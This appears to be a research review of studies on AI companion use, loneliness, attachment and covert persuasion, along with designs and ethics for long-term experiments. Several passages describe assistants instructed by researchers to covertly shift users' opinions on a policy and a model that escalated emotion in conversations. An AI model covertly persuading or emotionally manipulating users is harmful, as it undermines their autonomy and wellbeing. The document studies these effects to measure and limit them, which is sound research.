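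To test whether timing affected their result, the researchers estimated each person's use between the surveys by taking weighted averages of their two survey answers, with a range of weights, and adding random error. The link with lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as the first survey was given more weight. These estimates add no new information about the months in between, so they can't show whether a rise in use came before a fall in wellbeing.

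The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence that AI use can displace social contact. Two weeks without AI made people less lonely. The researchers measured social contact after the first week and loneliness at the end, so the proposed cause was measured before its effect. In an exploratory analysis, more time spent socialising and greater satisfaction with it each accounted for part of the fall in loneliness.

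Loneliness also fell more among people who'd had a ChatGPT account for longer, while their usual daily time on it made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. Most importantly, giving up a work tool is different from giving up a character one talks to every night, so these results may not apply to companion apps.

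### Loneliness over four surveys

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart, so they could better establish the order of events. Half of their 2,149 participants lived in the UK, and the rest lived in the US, Canada and Australia. In each round, 26% to 30% used chatbots for social purposes, according to Hedrih.

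That group is much broader than companion-app users. "Social purposes" included regular conversation, companionship, and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job would count.

Greater chatbot use predicted later loneliness on the single question about isolation, but not on the broader measure of social connection. People who were lonelier on either measure went on to use chatbots more. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

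In the Association for Psychological Science article, Dunn suggests that use predicted only isolation because feelings of isolation change more easily than social connection. On this account, social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would be unlikely to reshape. That is plausible, but isolation was also measured with a single question, which is more vulnerable to misreading and passing moods than a longer scale.

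Of the life events Folk and Dunn asked about, breakups tended to lower social connection four months later, but Hedrih reports that people did not use chatbots more after a breakup. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and isolation, since they would have to increase both. Gradual changes, such as worsening depression or a friendship that slowly ends, could still explain it.

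### Giving people a companion for a few weeks

Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they study people who did not choose the relationship. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study.

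The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which covered people's sense of belonging and their satisfaction with relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users felt a greater need for company, support or someone to talk to, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Replika may have reminded people of company they lacked, or the word games may have distracted the other group from wanting it. The difference could also be due to chance, because the study compared several outcomes across four surveys.

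People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more, usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano see this as one way chatbots might affect human relationships. But these people did not score differently on the social health scale. The word-game players, some of whom attributed humanlike qualities to the games, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so some participants may simply give higher ratings to everything.

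*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. The researchers asked 89 of them to use an ordinary assistant (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for emotional support, discussing personal matters with it for 10 minutes a day. The other 60 used AI as usual.

Attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. The difference of 33 percentage points has a wide interval, from 2 to 64. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because a one-point rise on a five-point scale doubles a score of 1 but adds only 25% to a score of 4. At the end, 40% of the emotional-use group agreed that they felt attached to their AI.

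The groups are harder to compare than in the Replika trial because people in the emotional-use group rated the assistant they had been given, while the others rated AI in general. People may become attached more easily to a particular assistant, especially after agreeing to confide in it every day.

### Why the trials and panels disagree

The table compares the evidence on loneliness and wellbeing.

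| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users, after about a year | Heavier and lighter use | Wellbeing 0.08 SD lower for each SD of intensity |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults, over 12 months | More and less social use | More isolation after greater use, but no significant loss of connection |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 people, after 21 days | Replika and word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
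| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, over 14 days | Two weeks and one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower after the longer break |

Some of the disagreement may only reflect a difference in precision. With 78 people using Replika and 77 playing word games, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 SD. Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed an effect as small as those the other researchers reported.

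The amount of use also differed greatly. Ten minutes a day with Replika for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours, and sessions that short were unlikely to replace an evening with friends. In the first Character.AI survey, the average answer about daily use fell between the options for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes. Someone who chats with the characters for half an hour every day spends more than 180 hours a year with them.

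Who the users are may matter as much as how long they chat. People in the Replika trial had agreed to do whichever task the researchers assigned, while Character.AI users had sought out AI characters and kept returning. If lonely or unhappy people are more likely to use the app this way, the panel would show lower wellbeing among heavy users even if the app were harmless, but a randomised trial would not.

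Lonely people might also benefit more. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions reported higher wellbeing, especially if they were very lonely. The article also cites research linking intensive use to lower wellbeing. An average across all users could hide effects in both directions.

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that lonely people felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. But a person might feel better for an hour every evening and still end the year with fewer friends. Ratings taken right after a chat would capture the relief but not the lost friendships, and surveys about the past four months would mostly miss the relief.

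### How trust and closeness develop

Interviews can reveal parts of this process that a yearly questionnaire misses. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* reports that Replika users interviewed by Skjuve and colleagues described growing trust, more personal disclosures and a sense that the chatbot knew them. Interviews with 25 people can't show how common this is, and people may remember a relationship as developing more smoothly than it did.

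The Character.AI panel raises doubts about whether disclosure drives closeness. More intensive use in the first survey predicted more comfort with disclosure a year later, but comfort with disclosure did not detectably predict more intensive use or more companionship. People may start to confide in a character because they already talk to it often. The result doesn't contradict the interviews, because surveys a year apart would miss a process that may happen within the first few weeks.

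In earlier research on Character.AI by the same team, users who disclosed more about themselves tended to have lower wellbeing. In human relationships, self-disclosure tends to have the opposite effect, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The AI may be a poor confidant, or people with more troubles may have more to confide.

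#### A new chatbot with an old companion's reputation

Hwang and colleagues studied how relationships form by giving 110 companion-app users a chatbot with no character of its own. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks, and it could draw on their earlier conversations. The researchers then compared participants' ratings of this chatbot with their earlier ratings of their own companions.

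People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they were less attached to the new chatbot than to their own companion by 0.30 points after the first week, 0.79 after the second, and 0.24 after the fourth. People may have at first carried over feelings from their existing relationship, then noticed the new chatbot's limitations, then become used to it.

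This carry-over makes it harder to study how a relationship starts. Experienced users bring expectations from another AI to a new chatbot, so a high rating in week one doesn't mean the chatbot created a bond in a single conversation.

The later recovery is less certain. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been the first to leave. The study also had no comparison group. Hwang and colleagues predict that most ratings would have matched those of the old companion after a few more conversations, but they base this on extending a curve fitted to four weeks of data. Once a curve of that shape turns upwards, it keeps rising, whereas a relationship might level off. Not every rating recovered. After four weeks, people still rated the intensity of the new relationship 0.81 points lower.

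### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds, partly because they give different names to very similar answers. Zhang and colleagues' measure of intensity includes whether users would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, Kirk and colleagues treated sadness at the end of the week's conversations as separation distress. Hwang and colleagues adapted a question from a Facebook addiction scale to ask whether people would become restless if someone stopped them from using their companion, and called this withdrawal.

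A person who is fond of a companion could agree with all three statements. In attachment theory, people form a bond with someone they see as safe and reliable, and feeling sad at losing them is normal. Addiction usually also involves losing control or continuing despite harm. Researchers can't distinguish attachment from addiction by asking only about missing the AI, so they need to ask about control and harm as well.

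Chandra and colleagues found that attachment could grow without a matching rise in dependence. Their dependence scale covered overreliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. Changes in the total score differed by less than one percentage point between the groups (interval −12 to 10). At the end of the study, about 15% of each group reported at least one symptom.

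Withdrawal rose by 18% among people using AI for emotional support and by 16% among those who used AI as usual, so the emotional conversations probably added little to it. Without the comparison group, the 18% rise would look like the beginning of an addiction.

Even the word "attached" meant different things to different participants. Of the 45 people in the emotional-use group whose attachment rose, 21 disagreed that they had developed an *emotional* attachment. They might have missed ChatGPT more as a useful tool than as a friend. Others clearly meant something deeper, including one participant who cried when saying goodbye to it.

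Folk and Dunn found that average use stayed stable, which suggests that addiction is not typical. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who returned had stopped using the app. A small minority could still be addicted.

### What these studies can tell us about persuasion

These researchers asked a lot about feelings and relationships but almost nothing about opinions on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether a year with AI characters changed anyone's political views, major decisions or beliefs about health. Folk and Dunn counted requests for advice on life decisions as social use but did not report which advice people followed.

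Chandra and colleagues came closest to measuring AI's influence on decisions, by asking participants how much they agreed with one statement about relying on AI for decisions and advice on important aspects of life. After five weeks, people in the emotional-use group agreed with it slightly more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.119). Because the statement was about reliance in general, the responses can't show whether the AI changed any particular decision or made it better or worse.

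The same researchers found that emotional use increased attachment but did not detectably change how positively people viewed AI as a whole (a difference of 1.8 percentage points, interval −1.9 to 5.6). If a stronger bond automatically made people more favourable to whatever an AI represents, their views of AI would be an obvious place to see it. But nobody had instructed these assistants to promote AI, so the result is only weak evidence of how attached users would respond if a companion argued for something.

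The Character.AI panel shows that some people keep using an AI that could influence them for a year or more. How often the characters say things that might influence them is unknown, because the researchers surveyed the users but did not examine what the characters told them. One user could spend 180 hours in a fantasy adventure without encountering any arguments about the real world, while another could discuss every family quarrel with a character that always takes their side.

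Companion-app users who spend less time with other people could be easier to persuade, since fewer friends would be there to object. This remains a guess, because these studies haven't established that chatbot use reduces time with other people, or that less time with others makes users easier to persuade. They therefore can't be used to estimate how persuasive a long-term AI companion is.

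## Study designs that could detect slow change

A slow effect is small at first, so researchers who hope to catch it need either many participants or a lot of time. In the field experiment on covert persuasion, the main comparison was between 1,154 people in the covert group and 1,412 in the other two groups. If Velez and colleagues had asked for opinions only once, at the end, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.040 SD:

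√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040

The researchers asked participants about universal basic income (UBI) up to six times before the persuasion began. Adjusting for those answers, and for a few other facts such as how much people trusted the platform, reduced the standard error from 0.040 to 0.018. Variance is the square of the standard error, and 0.018² is about a fifth of 0.040², so the adjustment removed roughly 80% of the variance. Without the adjustment, the researchers would have needed about five times as many people for the same precision.

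The sample was still too small to detect such a weak effect reliably. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and with an ordinary two-sided 5% test this requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error. For an effect of 0.034 SD, the number of people completing the final survey would have to be:

2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 / 0.034)² ≈ 5,600

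With the actual 2,566 participants, the power was slightly under 50%. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit them. At the same rate, recruiting 5,600 would take about 11 million emails, and only 12.1 million registered voters in the three states had a usable email address.

Showing that an effect is growing takes even more people. Suppose the gap between the groups rises steadily to 0.034 SD in week 8, so it is 0.017 SD in week 4. The growth between those weeks is half the size of the final gap, so detecting it takes four times as many people, or about 22,500, even if researchers can measure the change as precisely as the gap. Software companies can reach such numbers. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), for example, describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users per version. The effect of a one-off announcement page changed during the first week and was no longer detectable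 by the end of the third.

Researchers without millions of users can run the study for longer. If the gap kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.068 SD after 16 weeks, and about 1,400 people would be enough to detect it. But the extra weeks add little if influence levels off. More participants also drop out of a longer study, and answers from before the study become less useful as people's opinions drift.

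### Holdouts on a live product

A company can run a much longer experiment by withholding a feature from a random group of its users, called a holdout. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Facebook, which has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of 0.5% of its users since 2013. Facebook assigns new users at random when they join, and they stay in the same group for as long as they use the site. In 2022 the researchers offered 53,083 users in 13 countries money to give up Facebook for a month. The median user in the group without ads wanted $31.95, compared with $31.04 in the group with ads, and the difference was not statistically significant.

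An AI company could similarly give a random 0.5% of its users an assistant without memory, or with a cooler manner, and survey everyone two years later. This would isolate the effect of that one feature on people who use the assistant for their own reasons. However, surveys inside the product would miss anyone who had stopped using it, and the two groups might respond at different rates. On Facebook, 3.1% of the people without ads who saw the invitation completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with ads. Also, if the assistant changed users' opinions and they persuaded friends in the holdout group, that group's opinions would shift too, and the difference between the groups would understate the effect.

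*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, have learned from such tests. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and the experts thought effects rarely change direction later. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

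The exceptions are relevant to AI because several involve products that please people at first. When Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Effects can also grow without changing direction. The effects of extra advertising on the music service Pandora could more than double between two months and a year. These tests measured activity, not beliefs or attachment, but they show that two months can be too short to reveal the long-term effect.

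Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment is also a reason to be wary of surveys that compare heavy and light users. Researchers knew the true effect of advertising from random assignment and used it to check other methods. Methods that used only observed behaviour often gave biased estimates, sometimes in the wrong direction, even with detailed controls.

### Encouragement instead of assignment

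Researchers outside a company can't change its product, but they can randomly encourage some people to use it, for example with a free subscription. They then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and can estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people who used AI because of the offer.

Comparing users with non-users would not work, even when access is assigned at random. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba gave some customer-service agents an AI assistant. Of the agents with access, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Agents with less experience and lower customer ratings tended to use it more, so a simple comparison could make the AI look harmful.

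Encouragement works poorly when it changes few people's behaviour. Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people using AI from 50% to 60%, and use shifts opinions by 0.1 SD. The average difference between the groups is only 0.01 SD. Without earlier answers from the participants, a study needs about 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.1 SD and about 314,000 to detect 0.01 SD. The offer must also affect the outcome only through AI use. An advert praising the assistant's accuracy, for example, might increase trust in AI among people who never try it.

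### Changing the AI from session to session

Researchers can also randomise each conversation, so that the same person gets a warm assistant on Monday and a neutral one on Tuesday. Health-app researchers call this a micro-randomised trial. According to *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019), these trials often randomise each person hundreds or thousands of times and measure an outcome soon after each randomisation.

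This design is a good way to test whether a tactic becomes more or less effective with use. If a persuasive remark shifts opinions more in the fiftieth session than in the fifth, familiarity may be making the assistant more convincing. Because the study randomizes each session separately, persuasive and neutral sessions follow the same amount of earlier persuasion, on average.

Randomizing each session separately is less suited to measuring the total effect of months of persuasion. If each of 60 sessions has a 50% chance of being persuasive, about 95% of people will get between 22 and 38 persuasive sessions, so hardly anyone gets very many or very few. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) proposes a way to study long-term outcomes in these trials. Researchers could also give different people different chances of a persuasive session. With a 10% chance for some and 50% for others, the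 groups would average 6 and 30 persuasive sessions.

#### Why crossover trials fail

In a crossover trial, everyone gets both versions in random order, each for a longer period, and researchers compare each person with themselves. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but it assumes that the first version's effect has disappeared before researchers measure the second period.

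Suppose a persuasive assistant raises a person's support for a policy from 50 to 60 points in a month, and 6 of those 10 points remain a month after the person switches to a neutral assistant.

| Order | Month 1 | Month 2 | Persuasive minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, then neutral | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Neutral, then persuasive | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The average difference is 7 points, although the true effect is 10. If the full effect had lasted, the estimate would have been only 5. A crossover trial therefore underestimates lasting influence the most.

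A break between the two periods helps only if it is long enough for the first period's effect to fade. In the social media experiment on Velez and colleagues' platform, the effect of about a week of persuasion was still partly detectable eight weeks later. No break would be long enough for a belief that never fades. Using only the first month's data avoids the problem but turns the study into an ordinary trial with two separate groups.

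### Crossing familiarity with openness

The field experiment compared covert remarks from a familiar assistant with an open argument from an unfamiliar one. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | Covert remarks | Open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar assistant | 0.034 SD | Not tested |
| New assistant | Not tested | 0.36 SD |

Filling in the table would require a factorial design, which varies two or more things independently. Kirk and colleagues used one to combine five levels of warmth, two kinds of topic, and memory or no memory. Each of the 20 combinations had only about 100 people, but every comparison of memory with no memory could use the people in all 20.

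The missing test of open argument looks feasible. If familiarity increased the effect of an open conversation by a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.45 SD, about 900 people would be enough to detect the increase, assuming the same precision as in the field experiment. Testing whether familiarity helps covert persuasion more than open persuasion would be harder, because detecting a difference between two differences takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

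Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a new assistant. A familiar assistant has a reputation with the user and stored notes about them. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could give some people an assistant with a new name and the old notes, and others an assistant with a new name and no notes. Hwang and colleagues found that people carry over expectations from earlier assistants, so no assistant is entirely new to an experienced user.

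### Taking AI away

Fewer and fewer people have never used AI, so it is becoming harder to study its effects by introducing it to new users. Researchers can instead ask existing users to stop using AI, as Zhao and colleagues did in their deactivation experiment between May and July 2026. They screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and recruited 625 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

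The control group also stopped using AI, but only for one day, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same experiment. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. It also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from their phones. Of the people who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. The p-value implies a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be negligible. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more. The two-week group also reported more social support, but its mood, broader wellbeing and working time did not change detectably. The gap between the groups in daily interactions widened over the two weeks.

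When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and 42% described little or no change. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If asking colleagues and relatives for help explains the fall in loneliness, many participants either didn't notice this or didn't think to mention it.

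Unusually, the group with the harder task lost fewer people. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money is a likely reason, since the bonus for complying was $80 per person in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. Weighting the answers to correct for dropout gave similar results, but the people who quit may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

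Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. If everyday AI use had been causing the loneliness directly, going back to it should have brought the loneliness back. The difference may have lasted because people kept up new social habits, or because quitting changed how they answered.

#### Why stopping is not the reverse of using

A withdrawal experiment measures the effect of stopping, which can differ greatly from the effect of years of use. Suppose three years with an assistant made someone 5 points lonelier, 1 point because chatting takes up their evenings and 4 because they lost touch with friends. Two weeks without AI could free up their evenings but probably wouldn't restore the friendships, so the experiment would measure an effect of 1 point.

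The difference matters even more for opinions. If an assistant convinced someone last year that a policy was wise, taking the assistant away won't remove the belief, so a withdrawal experiment could find no effect on opinions even if the cumulative influence had been large.

Stopping can also have effects of its own, since people may enjoy the challenge, struggle with work they normally delegate to AI, or make plans to fill the time. Their colleagues still use AI, so two weeks without it in 2026 does not recreate life before chatbots. The experiment also excluded anyone who would not stop for $40 a week, and those people may depend on AI the most.

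Withdrawing the treatment is more informative at the end of a longer trial. Researchers could switch a random half of the persuaded group to a neutral assistant to test whether the effect depends on continued contact.

### Measuring without changing the answer

Asking people about UBI every week may make them think about it more, notice when the assistant mentions it, or stick to an answer they remember giving. Control groups get the same questions, so the comparison is still fair, but the result applies to people who are questioned every week. Velez and colleagues mixed the UBI question with others about policy and AI, which made its importance less obvious.

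Researchers can measure the effect of questioning by surveying a random subgroup only at the end. If the assistant's influence looks the same in that subgroup, the weekly questions probably had little effect. Dropping the earlier questions for everyone would make the estimates less precise, because the answers to them removed most of the variance. Asking most of them before the treatment begins is a reasonable compromise.

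Recorded behaviour can replace some survey questions, and it sometimes differs from what people report. At the follow-up to the deactivation experiment, the two-week group reported spending less time with AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records don't cover other AI products or people who declined to share their data, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely on self-reported use alone.

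Researchers can also measure how much people value a product by offering them real money to stop using it. The Facebook researchers made each person a single random offer of between $5 and $100 to stop using the site, and told them that some of those who accepted would be paid to do it. An AI company could make similar offers to a different random sample of users each month. This would track how much people value the assistant as they get used to it, without asking anyone twice, but it would not distinguish affection for the assistant from its usefulness.

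#### When the AI changes during the study

A commercial assistant may get a new model or memory system several times a year. If users become more attached in month six, the cause could be six months of contact or last week's update. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running a model whose files they controlled, but this meant using one that was already dated. Velez and colleagues kept their persuasive instruction unchanged and added new platform features for everyone.

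Companies often can't keep a product unchanged during a long experiment. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such an experiment measures the effect of a sequence of versions, and that there is no settled way to work out what the final version would have done alone. Staggered starting dates would help. If some people begin in January and others in April, researchers can survey both groups in June, when they are using the same model and seeing the same news but have different amounts of experience.

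### Consent, monitoring and stopping rules

Telling people exactly how an assistant will try to persuade them would put them on guard, so researchers usually ask for consent in general terms. Velez and colleagues warned participants they might encounter persuasive information but did not reveal the topic. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. The platform alerted the researchers to unsafe exchanges, and in the social media experiment the assistant was instructed to stop arguing if a user showed distress. The ethics statement does not mention debriefing participants afterwards on what was done and why.

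Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone in their memory trial, including those who quit early, told them which assistant they had used, and offered to delete their data. Before the trial, they tested the system on 119 people and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions for every group.

A debriefing may not undo persuasion. When researchers told shoppers that a chatbot had been steering them towards sponsored products, most kept their choices. If an AI has covertly tried to persuade participants for months, researchers should probably also give them the opposing arguments and survey them later to check whether the influence has faded. Choosing a low-stakes topic limits the harm if the influence persists.

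Treatments that build attachment carry a different risk, because ending the study may cause distress. Kirk and colleagues gave participants educational material every week and, at the end, a longer explanation that included information about relationships with AI. Every conversation also had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, but participants used it only for technical problems.

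A button like that can catch a crisis but not a gradual decline. In the same trial, people who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, and no single conversation would have revealed this difference. In a year-long study, an independent monitor should therefore compare the groups' wellbeing at regular intervals and stop the treatment if the gap passes a limit set in advance.

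The limit for raising an alarm has to allow for chance. Twelve independent monthly checks at the usual 5% threshold would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower, because people's answers tend to be similar from one month to the next, but still well above 5%. Researchers can use a stricter threshold for each check, although they may prefer to accept some false alarms when the possible harm is serious.

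Company holdouts raise the sharpest questions about consent, because users may never learn they are in an experiment. No institutional review board examined the Facebook study. Withholding ads is unlikely to hurt people, but secretly giving a random group a more affectionate or more opinionated assistant for several years could. A company could get much of the same evidence more safely by giving the random group a less affectionate assistant or one that avoids taking sides.
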